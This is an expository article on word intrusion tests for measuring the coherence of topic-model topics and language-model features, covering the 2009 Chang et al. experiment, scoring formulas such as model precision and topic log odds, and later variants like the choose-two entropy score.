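# Word intrusion tests: measuring the coherence of topics and of language-model features

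## Topics, features and why their meaning has to be tested

A word intrusion test measures whether words that a statistical model has grouped together also seem to human readers to belong together. The experimenter takes a few words from one group, adds a word from elsewhere (the intruder) and asks people to pick it out. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test to judge topic models, which are programs that look for themes in large collections of text. Researchers have since applied the idea to word vectors and, under the name intruder detection, to features inside large language models.

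In one list from the 2009 paper, "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people spot "apple" at once because the other five words are animals. In another, "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", nothing stands out. One of the six may be an intruder, but the other five have nothing obvious in common, so a reader who has to choose will mostly guess. How easily people find the intruder is therefore evidence of whether the other five words belong together. This indirect test is needed because nobody can look up whether a group of words is right.

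### What a topic model learns

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) defines it through an imagined process that generates documents. A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so every word has some probability under every topic, and the probabilities within a topic add up to one. Each document has its own mixture of topics, say 60% genetics and 40% data analysis. The process produces each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) gives the example of an invented genetics topic in which "gene" has probability 0.04, "dna" 0.02 and "genetic" 0.01. These are the topic's top words, but their probabilities are small because a topic has to spread its probability over thousands of words.

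People don't write this way, but the account is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the documents alone, looking for the topics and mixtures that are likely to have produced them. Blei fitted a model with 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. One topic's list of most probable words starts with "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes", and another's starts with "disease", "host" and "bacteria". A person added the headings "Genetics" and "Disease" above the two lists. The algorithm had no information about either subject, and the articles had no labels.

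Such names are easy to give, perhaps too easy. Blei and colleagues found a topic in some 16,000 newswire articles that they named "Education". Its fifteen top words include school, students and teachers, but also Manigat, Namphy and Haiti. (Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy both led Haiti in 1988.) Education is therefore only part of what the topic captures. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues say that they use the word "topic" to exploit intuitions about text, and that they make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their utility in representing probability distributions on sets of words.

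An engineer can check a spam filter's answers against messages that people have already sorted, but a topic model has no comparable set of correct answers. Its training is unsupervised, meaning that the documents come without theme labels, and, as Chang and colleagues point out, no gold-standard list of topics exists for every corpus. Two historians who each listed fifty themes for twenty years of the *New York Times* would be very unlikely to choose the same fifty.

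The older yardstick, held-out likelihood, gets round the problem by scoring prediction. The researcher sets aside part of the collection (often 10% or 20%), fits the model to the rest, and computes how probable the model makes the documents it has not seen. Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, call this a natural metric for a statistical model, and it is. Papers often report it as perplexity:

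$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

Here $p(\mathbf{w}_d)$ is the probability the model gives to the words of unseen document $d$, and $N_d$ is the number of words in that document. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model predicts each word as well, on average, as guessing uniformly among 1,000 candidates.

This formula depends only on the blend of topics, and different topics can make the same blend. Suppose that every document in a collection consists of animal words and fruit words, with the animal share somewhere between 30% and 70%. One model has a pure animal topic and a pure fruit topic. A second model has a topic with 70% animal words and 30% fruit words, and another topic with the proportions swapped. If each model is free to choose the mixture for each document, the two can give every word in every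 document exactly the same probability. For example, a document with 70% animal words is a 70/30 mixture in the first model and consists entirely of one topic in the second. The models then predict equally well, but a reader might still tell them apart, because a topic in the second model could easily list apple beside dog and cow.

Blei points out that people use topic models to organise and explore large collections, and that there is no technical reason to suppose that models with higher held-out accuracy are easier to interpret. The 2009 experiments tested whether they are in practice.

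### Dimensions, neurons and latents

Word vectors raise the same difficulty. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program assigns to a word so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Nobody decides in advance what each position in the list, called a dimension, represents. To find out, researchers typically sort the vocabulary by each word's value at that position, from highest to lowest, and read the first few words, as in *SPINE* (2017), a method for making word vectors easier to interpret.

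There is good reason not to expect single dimensions of ordinary word vectors to be meaningful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine applying a random linear transformation to all the vectors and then undoing it in the weights that come next. The network still computes the same thing, but its dimensions are completely different. The original dimensions were therefore not special, and a meaning such as gender may lie along a direction that mixes many of them. Researchers have to look for that direction, for example by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man".

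There is more reason to look for meaning in a single neuron than in a single dimension of a word vector. A neuron is one unit in a layer of a neural network. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and the output is its activation. Because the function acts on each unit separately, a random transformation would change what the network computes, so the individual units are special in a way that the dimensions of a word vector are not. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this encourages meanings to line up with neurons, but it does not guarantee that they will. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in a vision network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. For language, *From Approximation to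 Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Someone who collected the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would get something like the platypus list, or a few coherent lists mixed together.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, which does little harm as long as the features are rarely active at the same time. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features and two neurons, in which each feature starts with its own neuron. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond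 to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

On either account, single neurons are a poor place to look for single meanings, and this is what led researchers to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that they train on the activations of the first. It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers $a$, usually much longer than $x$ and with nearly all entries at zero. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, with the entries of $a$ as the weights. In a common version, training minimises

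$$\|x - Wa\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $a$, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few nonzero entries. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each element is called a latent. To learn what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active.

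Latents may or may not correspond to anything the original network uses. Shi and colleagues treat them as estimates of features whose true identity is usually unknown. "Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They use the last, which they admit is slightly circular. In everyday use, researchers apply the word more loosely to any unit or direction whose activity they treat as having a meaning. In this looser sense, a latent is a feature that an SAE has learned.

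Readers see all of these objects in much the same form, as the top of a ranked list, which they then try to name. A topic ranks words by probability, a word-vector dimension ranks them by their value at one position, and a neuron or a latent ranks passages by activation. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) describes how people interpret a word-vector dimension by trying to group its most distinctive words. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, think the likeness goes deeper. They write down a version of LDA for continuous vectors and derive the SAE's training objective from it, with latents as the topics and activations as the amounts of each topic in a document. The derivation needs some strong assumptions, including that each document is the sum of a great many small contributions. With or without the mathematics, readers are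 tempted to name the list, and with a little effort they could describe even the platypus list as "words from a children's encyclopedia".

### Coherence

The platypus list lacks the coherence of a good list. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe coherence as human readers' intangible sense that a set of terms, viewed together, lets them identify a category. One topic in their paper contains the terms spore, basidia, spores, mycologist and hyphae. A reader who knows that basidia and hyphae are parts of fungi sees a very tight group, but one who doesn't may be unsure about half the terms. Similarly, Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts before training because early trials had demanded too much encyclopedic knowledge. Coherence is therefore best understood as the degree to which a particular reader can see the items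 in a list as belonging together. Measuring it directly requires people, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of employing them as one of the main obstacles to word intrusion tests. It also describes human evaluation of topics as still scarce compared with automated scores.

A coherent list of words can still be given a false label. The *New York Times* collection in the 2009 study had a vocabulary of 8,269 words, and the raters saw only the top five words of a topic. A reader who labels a topic "animals" after seeing five words is guessing about the other 8,264. For example, the first five words of the "Education" topic are school, students, schools, education and teachers, which are highly coherent, but a reader who saw only those would miss Manigat, the tenth word.

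A topic can be coherent without being useful. For example, a topic consisting of the names of the months would be perfectly coherent but would tell a historian almost nothing about an archive.

Neural networks also raise the question of what the network does with a feature. This question hardly arises for a topic model, because readers see the same word probabilities that the model predicts with. A latent, however, comes from a second network trained afterwards, and Shi and colleagues note that a feature people can describe well in words may not be one that the network uses. They sort claims about features into six levels, none of which concerns whether a person finds the top passages alike. At the lowest level, the feature's value leaves some statistical trace in the activations. Near the top, changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed.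 At the highest level, an explanation in terms of features predicts what the network will do in cases not used to build the explanation.

A test of coherence can be unreliable or invalid. Its reliability is the degree to which repeating it gives the same result, say with new raters or a different intruder, and its validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting the letters in a topic's top words would be perfectly reliable but would have no validity as a measure of coherence. Researchers often argue that an easily computed score is valid because it correlates with human judgments. Correlation describes how closely two scores rise and fall together across the same topics, from 1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no such tendency) to −1 (one falls as the other rises). A high correlation is some evidence of validity, but two scores can also move together because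 both depend on something else, such as how common the words are.

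## The word intrusion test and its first results

In 2009 a typical paper on topic models reported held-out likelihood and printed a few topics as examples. Chang and colleagues objected that nobody was measuring the topics themselves, even though researchers called them meaningful themes and the scholarly search engine Rexa already showed them to users. They devised two tasks for people with no special training. Raters judge the words of a single topic in the word intrusion task, and in the topic intrusion task they judge whether a document fits the topics the model assigned to it.

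### Choosing the six words

The experimenter picks one of the model's topics at random and takes its five most probable words. The experimenter then adds an intruder, drawn at random from words that have a low probability in this topic and a high probability in some other topic, and shuffles the six words so that no one can identify the intruder by its position.

Both conditions on the pool guard against a misleading score. Suppose a topic's top words are dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. Without the low-probability condition, the intruder could be "sheep", which might well be the topic's sixth word. Raters would have no odd word to find, and a good topic would get a bad score. The condition lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, "fox" could have a low probability in a topic about farm animals and a high probability in one about hunting, but raters might not spot it because a fox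 is also an animal.

The intruder must have a high probability in another topic so that raters are less likely to spot it just because it is rare. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so an intruder chosen only for its low probability in the topic being tested would often be a word like "basidia". Raters would pick it because it looks odd, even from an incoherent list like the platypus one, and the incoherent topic would score well. A word that is prominent in another topic, such as "apple", is usually too ordinary to stand out in this way. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* describes a 2026 version of the test with a constraint that is also meant to stop raters from using word frequency as a cue.

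Chang and colleagues told raters to focus on the meanings of the words and ignore grammar and spelling. To make the task more engaging, they let raters see the "correct" answer after responding, presented as if another user had given it. This could have taught raters to imitate the model, but the researchers encouraged them to follow their own opinions and found no sign of bias in small trials.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), who reused the 2009 data in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, report that the six words shown for a topic, including the intruder, varied slightly from one rater to the next. A topic's score therefore averages over several intruders as well as several raters, which reduces the effect of a single very easy or very hard intruder but can't eliminate it. Critics object that the test measures how distinct a topic is from outside words more than how closely its own words are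 related.

Later researchers have changed the test slightly. Hoyle and colleagues drew five words at random from a topic's top ten, which covers more of the list. The 2026 version used four top words and one intruder.

### Scoring the answers

Chang and colleagues call their score model precision. It is the share of raters who pick the true intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

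Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder for topic $k$ of model $m$, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that rater $s$ picks, and $S$ is the number of raters. $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if the two words match and zero if they don't. The 2009 study had eight raters per topic, so scores range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. If seven raters pick the intruder, "apple", and one picks "horse", the model precision is 7/8, or 0.875.

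A rater who has no idea will still be right one time in six, so a topic with no coherence at all should score about 0.167 on average. Test makers have an old remedy for this, which Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. It assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly among all the choices. With $C$ choices, blind guessing produces one right answer for every $C-1$ wrong ones, so the examiner subtracts $W/(C-1)$ from the number right, where $W$ is the number wrong. When everybody answers, dividing by the number of answers turns this into

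$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

where chance is $1/C$. The corrected score is 1 if every rater is right and averages 0 if every rater guesses. With six words, seven correct answers out of eight give 0.85 and five give 0.55. One correct answer gives −0.05, and none gives −0.20.

Chang and colleagues reported the share of correct answers without correcting for guessing. This is harmless within a single study because, as Frary notes, the correction is linear when nobody omits a question, so it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The correction matters when researchers compare tests with different numbers of choices. An accuracy of 40% is corrected to 0.28 with six words, 0.25 with five and 0.20 with four.

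Raters with partial knowledge can raise the corrected score, so it is not the share of raters who saw the theme. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer because people with partial knowledge can rule out some choices before they guess. A rater might see that dog, cat and cow belong together and guess among the other three words. If every rater did this, a third of them would be right and the corrected score would be 0.20, the same as if a fifth of the raters knew the answer and the rest guessed blindly.

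A low score can also reflect how little the raters know about the collection. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, one topic from the *New York Times* contained bedroom, bath, taxes, market, listed, kitchen and broker. Only 23% of raters found the intruder, a corrected score of 0.08, which is hardly better than guessing. But the words are typical of the newspaper's property listings, and an editor who handled those listings might have recognised the topic.

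Eight raters also leave a lot to luck. If the true rate for a topic is $p$, meaning the share of a very large group of raters who would find the intruder, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

which for $p = 0.8$ and $S = 8$ is about 0.14. All eight raters would find the intruder of such a topic about one time in six, and five or fewer would find it about one time in five. A reader who saw scores of 1.0 and 0.625 for two topics could easily think them very different when their true rates were the same. Averages over a whole model are steadier. With 50 topics at this rate, the error due to the raters falls to about 0.02, provided that they answer independently. Even so, Hoyle and colleagues later calculated that such studies need at least fifteen raters per topic.

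### When raters agree on the wrong word

One of the 50 topics that LDA found in the *New York Times* articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". When raters looked for the intruder in this topic, seven out of eight chose "taxis", but the model had put that word in the topic. At most one rater can have picked the true intruder, so the model precision was 0.125 or lower, which is below chance.

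People who guess will pick the intruder about one time in six. If a large group of raters finds it much less often than that, something must be drawing them to another word, probably one that the model should have left out. Frary notes that people can get a negative corrected score on ordinary exams when they are misinformed and firmly reject the right answer. Here the raters were well informed and could see that the model, which supplies the answer key, had made a mistake.

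With only eight raters, a score below chance proves little by itself. Eight people guessing would give at most one correct answer about 60% of the time. The agreement among seven of the raters is more persuasive, because the probability that at least seven of eight guessers would choose the same one of the topic's five words is about 1 in 8,000.

Model precision discards this information because it counts every wrong answer alike. The platypus list would score about 0.167 on average, slightly more than the political topic, even though most readers could name the political topic's theme and would want to delete only one word. Anyone repairing a topic or deciding whether to keep it should therefore look at how many raters chose each word.

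### Topic intrusion

A topic with a coherent list of words may still be assigned to the wrong documents. In the topic intrusion task, raters see the title and first few sentences of a document together with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics to which the model gives the largest shares of the document. The fourth is chosen at random from the topics with low shares, and raters have to identify it. Chang and colleagues showed only the opening to save time, but they add that the opening of a newspaper or encyclopedia article tends to summarise the rest, and that people who search a collection usually see a similar excerpt.

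For this task they use a score called topic log odds, which depends on how bad each mistake is by the model's own reckoning:

$$\text{TLO}_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_*} - \log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_s}\right)$$

In this formula, $\hat\theta^m_{d,j}$ is the share of document $d$ that model $m$ assigns to topic $j$, $j_*$ is the true intruder, and $j_s$ is the topic that rater $s$ picks. A correct answer contributes zero, which is the maximum. Suppose a document's three main topics have shares of 60%, 25% and 10%, and the intruder has 0.1%. With natural logarithms, a rater who wrongly picks the 10% topic contributes −4.6, and one who picks the 60% topic contributes −6.4. If one rater makes each of these mistakes and the other six are right, the document's score is about −1.4.

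The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to zero. Chang and colleagues explain that documents about specific, unambiguous things are easy for both people and the model to assign to topics. The article "Book" scored near the bottom. It touches on history, science and commerce, and the themes LDA found in it did not closely match those people saw. A poor score may reflect the article as much as the model, since people are also likely to disagree about what an article like "Book" is mainly about.

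Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) exposed a flaw in the log odds in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*. They repeated the task with five models on two collections, Associated Press news and varied British texts. One model was a baseline built to cluster similar words into topics and then spread every document almost evenly over all 100 topics. Raters found its intruders only 39% of the time on the news and 48% on the British texts, compared with 84% and 66% for LDA. The baseline nevertheless had by far the best log odds, −0.12 and −0.10, while LDA had −0.78 and −1.84.

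This is because, under the formula, a mistake lowers the score by only 0.2 if a document's main topics have shares of about 1.1% and the intruder has 0.9%. Raters who were all wrong would still produce an excellent score. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the share of correct answers, which is model precision applied to topics, is the more robust measure. Their baseline also shows why a test of words is not enough. Its topics described the documents poorly, even though one of them (river, creek, lake, rivers, dam and so on) was very coherent.

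### The 2009 experiment

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model that differ in what they assume about a document's mixture of topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest, assumes nothing about the mixture and estimates a separate one for every document, so the number of parameters grows with the collection. LDA assumes that all the mixtures come from one common distribution, in which the shares of different topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows the shares to be correlated, so it can learn, for example, that documents about genetics often also discuss disease.

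They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. This produced eighteen fitted models with 1,800 topics in total. They held out 20% of each collection to test prediction. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for a fee. Each job had ten questions and paid 7 to 15 cents, and eight different workers did each one.

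The researchers measured prediction in two ways. The first was the average log likelihood per word in the unseen documents, where values closer to zero are better. The second was predictive rank. They sorted the vocabulary by the probability that the model gave each word in a particular document, then averaged the positions of the words that occurred there. Lower ranks are better. Each cell in the table gives the log likelihood followed by the rank.

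| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
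| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

Chang and colleagues say that CTM generally predicted best. CTM had the best rank in five of the six comparisons, which clearly supports this, but it had the best likelihood in only three, and by small margins. Even in its best case, Wikipedia with 150 topics, its perplexity was about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for LDA, an improvement of 4%.

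Human raters ranked the models differently. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases and CTM did worst. The precision of pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, which Chang and colleagues think may be due to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training documents. The models' average precision was roughly 0.65 to 0.8, far above the chance level of 0.167, so people usually found the intruder whichever model had produced the topic. LDA and pLSI also generally had better log odds than CTM in topic intrusion.

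The researchers also used WordNet, a database of English word senses and the relations between them, to check whether properties of the words could account for the scores. Model precision was somewhat lower for words with many senses (a correlation of −0.235) and only slightly higher for words that were more similar on a standard WordNet-based measure (0.109). The weak link with similarity is not very surprising, since raters did well on a topic containing artist, gallery and museum, even though an artist and a museum are very different kinds of things.

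### Why the correlated model did worst

Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may have put CTM at a disadvantage. An intruder has to be prominent in another topic, but that topic can be related to the one being tested. CTM is designed to find topics that occur together, so its intruders may often come from a closely related topic. A rater might have to find "bacteria" among gene, dna, genome, genetic and sequence, which is harder than finding "taxis". CTM would then get low scores even if its topics were as coherent as LDA's.

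They offer this explanation only as a possibility, and the experiment can't show whether it is true. A direct test would give topics from all three models intruders that are equally distant in meaning from the topic. If CTM then scored as well as the other two, the choice of intruders would explain its lower scores.

The explanation fits the topic intrusion results less well. A topic that often accompanies a document's main topics tends to receive a sizable share of that document, so it is less likely to be the intruder. The log odds may have put CTM at a disadvantage for another reason. The settings for LDA and pLSI in effect add one imaginary word from every topic to each document. The processed *New York Times* articles averaged about 120 words, so with 50 topics no topic's share of a typical article could fall below about 0.6%. CTM had no such minimum. If it gave intruders much smaller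 shares, raters' mistakes would have lowered its score more, and the scoring could explain some of its deficit.

CTM's poor showing also did not hold on every corpus. When Bhatia and colleagues repeated the topic intrusion task, raters found the intruder 64% of the time for CTM and 84% for LDA on the Associated Press articles, but 66% of the time for both models on the British texts.

### Whether better prediction makes topics worse

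The best-known finding of the 2009 paper is that models with higher likelihood tended to have less interpretable topics. Chang and colleagues plotted the average precision of each fitted model against its likelihood, and the regression line for each kind of model sloped downwards. They concluded that there is often a trade-off between interpretability and likelihood, and advised researchers to evaluate models by their performance on real tasks.

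The slopes are weak evidence for a general trade-off. Within one collection, each line has only three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. Likelihood rose with the number of topics in every case, so the effect of better prediction cannot be separated from that of dividing a collection into more, finer topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. The pattern was even weaker in topic intrusion, where the log odds of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics and only CTM's got worse as its likelihood improved.

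Boyd-Graber, who co-wrote the paper, draws a safer, more modest conclusion in his lecture slides *Topic Models*, which is that higher likelihood does not imply higher interpretability, either within one kind of model or across several. The experiment is good evidence for this claim, because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the assumption that better prediction guarantees better topics. Showing that better prediction generally makes topics worse would require many more models, preferably including some that differ in likelihood but have the same number of topics.

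Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018) provide such a comparison in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, although they measured coherence with an automatic score, based on how often the top words occur together, instead of asking people. They trained all their models on the same collection of newsgroup messages, and they trained LDA by two methods with 50 topics each. A variational approximation, from the family of methods that Chang and colleagues had used for LDA, gave a perplexity of 1,046 and a coherence of 0.11. Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each word's topic given the topics of all the other words, did better on both measures, with a perplexity of 728 and a coherence of 0.17.

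Other models in the same study do fit a trade-off. ProdLDA, a neural model, reached a coherence of 0.28 with a perplexity of 1,172, so its topics scored much better than those of Gibbs-trained LDA, but its predictions were much worse. However, when Ding and colleagues added a reward for coherent topics to the training of their own neural model, its coherence rose from 0.18 to 0.28, matching ProdLDA's, while its perplexity barely changed, from 780 to 775. If the automatic score is a fair measure of coherence, a model's topics can become much more coherent without its predictions getting worse.

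## Separation from an outsider and closeness among the members

A rater who picks "apple" out of a list of animals has found the word least like the others. An intruder can stand out because the other words are close together, or because it is so far from all of them that it would stand out in almost any list. Model precision therefore measures separation, meaning how far the intruder is from the top words compared with how far they are from each other. It only partly reflects closeness, which depends on the top words alone.

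Some invented lists show how the two can come apart. The last column is a guess at how most readers would do.

| Kind of list | Top words | Intruder | Likely model precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight group, distant intruder | oak, birch, maple, elm, ash | jealousy | Near 1 |
| Loose group, distant intruder | hammer, sofa, bottle, bicycle, envelope | jealousy | Near 1 |
| Tight group, near intruder | oak, birch, maple, elm, ash | pine | Low |
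| Two unrelated subgroups | violin, cello, flute, gearbox, carburettor | parsley | Fairly high |

The household objects would score about as well as the trees, because "jealousy" is the only word that doesn't name an object. But nobody could say what a topic with those five top words was about.

With "pine" as the intruder, the list of trees would score badly. Pine is the only conifer, but few raters would think of that, and many would choose "ash" because it also means the residue of a fire. The top words haven't changed, so the whole drop in the score comes from the intruder.

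The instruments and car parts have no common theme, but "parsley" is the only word unrelated to any of the others, so most raters would probably find it. If the intruder were "clutch", there would be three instruments and three car parts, and raters could only guess. A more direct way to catch a mixed topic like this is to ask raters whether the words come from one topic or two, as the word-mixing task in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* does.

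### Asking for two words

Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, tried to measure closeness with a small change to the test. Raters still see five top words and an intruder, but they have to choose two words that don't belong. The instructions read, "Four words belong together, and two of them do not." This is untrue of a good topic, in which all five top words belong together, so raters who reject the intruder must also reject one of the topic's own words. Different raters should reject different words if the five are equally close, but most should reject the same one if it fits badly.

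Morstatter and Liu measure how evenly these choices are spread with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the second choices that go to the topic's $i$-th word. If each word gets a fifth of them, the entropy is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, which is the maximum for five words. If nine raters in ten reject the same word and the tenth rejects another, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if everyone rejects the same word, it is zero. The formula in the paper has no scaling factor, but the published scores never exceed 1, which suggests that Morstatter and Liu divided the entropy by its maximum. With that scaling, an even spread scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 0.202.

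This score stays high unless a very large share of raters choose the same word. If half the raters reject one word and the other half split evenly among the remaining four, the entropy is still 2 bits and the score is 0.86.

They tried the test on 185 LDA topics from 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Across these topics, the rank correlation between the choose-two score and model precision was only 0.09. Some topics on which every rater found the intruder had very different choose-two scores, from 0.202 to 1.000. Four of them were:

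| Top words | Intruder | Choose-two score |
|---|---|---|
| film, series, show, television, films | bubblegrunge | 1.000 |
| railway, station, road, line, route | anagarika | 0.946 |
| language, century, word, english, greek | drew | 0.373 |
| canada, canadian, north, ontario, http | shipping | 0.202 |

The new score revealed a problem in the Canadian topic that model precision did not. The topic's second odd word is presumably "http", part of a web address.

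Morstatter and Liu take the low correlation as a sign that the two scores measure different aspects of a topic. They may be right, but the choice of intruders makes this hard to judge. Almost anyone would pick "bubblegrunge" out of almost any list. Chang and colleagues had tried to avoid such easy intruders by requiring the word to be prominent in another topic, while the 2016 test required only a low-probability word. If most of the intruders were this easy, most topics would have had a precision close to 1, and with so little variation, precision couldn't have correlated strongly with any other score.

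The choose-two score correlated strongly (−0.844) with the average WordNet distance between pairs of top words, so topics whose words were closer in meaning tended to have more evenly spread second choices. This is the best evidence that the score measures closeness. However, the score also correlated negatively (−0.582) with a standard measure of how often the top words occur together, so topics whose words occurred together more often tended to score worse. Morstatter and Liu don't explain this result.

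### Random lists and weak members

Two years later, Morstatter and Liu (2018) published a longer study with controls, *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, using 4,351 abstracts of projects funded by the European Research Council and 258,919 Yahoo News articles. This time the intruder had to be among the top five words of another topic. Eight raters judged each list. The correlation between the two scores was still weak, with an absolute value of 0.29 for both collections.

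The controls included lists of words drawn at random from each collection. These lists scored very low on model precision, as they should, but their median choose-two score was very high. Raters couldn't agree on a second odd word because all the words were equally odd. Chance alone gives a high choose-two score, averaging about 0.81 when eight raters each reject one of five words at random.

Morstatter and Liu therefore recommend using the two scores together. They consider a topic interpretable when both are high, and call high model precision "necessary but not sufficient". One topic from the abstracts had the words "methods", "data", "information", "analysis" and "large", with "diesel" as the intruder. Its model precision was 1.00, but its choose-two score was 0.00 because the raters agreed on "large" as the other word to reject.

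But a score of zero shows only that raters agree on which member is weakest, and it may be only slightly weaker than the rest. "Large" is the only adjective in that topic, but most people could still name the theme. A list such as dog, cat, horse, pig and goldfish would probably also score close to zero, although all five are animals that people keep.

High scores on both measures don't guarantee coherence either. The household objects would score high on both, because "jealousy" stands out and no other word does. A real topic from the news articles comes fairly close to this. Its top words were "number", "system", "transactions", "card" and "money", and its intruder was "flees". It scored 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on choose-two. A reader might guess that the topic is about payments, but "number" and "system" would fit almost any topic.

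A topic can also be coherent without high precision. Another news topic, with the words injury, left, list, return and surgery, had a precision of zero, though it looks like a good topic about injured athletes. Its intruder, "tests-results", fits the topic quite well.

The 2018 study also reports correlations with WordNet, but they can't all be right if they cover the same topics. For the research abstracts, the rank correlation between model precision and the WordNet measure is 1.000, so the two put the topics in the same order. Any third score should then correlate equally with both, but the choose-two score correlates at 0.750 with the WordNet measure and only 0.29 with model precision. The evidence that the choose-two score measures closeness therefore comes mainly from the 2016 result.

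Morstatter and Liu propose a separate test for topics that mix two themes, which some researchers call chimeras. Raters see a topic's top 20 words and choose one of three categories (sport, business or entertainment for the news articles) or none. The score compares how their answers are divided among the categories with how the topic is divided among documents already labelled by category. A topic that is half sport and half business should split the raters evenly between the two. The test needs labelled documents. Raters also find themes very readily, and when they saw random words from the news articles, about 88% of their answers named a category, most often sport.

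### How the choice of intruder changes the score

Each of these scores depends on both the topic and the intruder, so an experimenter can raise or lower a topic's score by changing only the intruder.

Distance in meaning probably matters most. Wohlgenannt, Barinova and colleagues (2019) clearly demonstrate this in *Creation and Evaluation of Datasets for Distributional Semantics Tasks*, although they tested programs instead of people. Experts on two series of fantasy novels put together groups of three related words, such as Ned, Robb and Arya of the Stark family in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. They then chose 20 intruders for each group, five at each of four levels of difficulty. The programs had learned word vectors from the novels. For each question, they averaged the vectors of the three related words and one intruder, then picked the word furthest from the average. Guessing would be right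 25% of the time.

The table shows the accuracy of three of the nine programs on *A Song of Ice and Fire*, each based on a different method of learning vectors.

| Difficulty | Example of an intruder | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | Theon, who lived with the Starks | 74.6% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| Fairly hard | Bolton, the name of a connected family | 69.7% | 70.6% | 56.2% |
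| Medium | Harrenhal, an otherwise unrelated name | 92.2% | 64.7% | 89.3% |
| Easiest | sword | 95.5% | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The groups are the same at every level, so the differences within a column come from the intruders. The effect was even larger on the Harry Potter books, where the same version of word2vec went from 37% with the hardest intruders to 91% with the easiest. The experts' difficulty levels didn't always match the programs' results, since all three programs did worse on the fairly hard intruders than on the hardest. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, people's accuracy also fell slightly as intruders became more similar to the topic's words.

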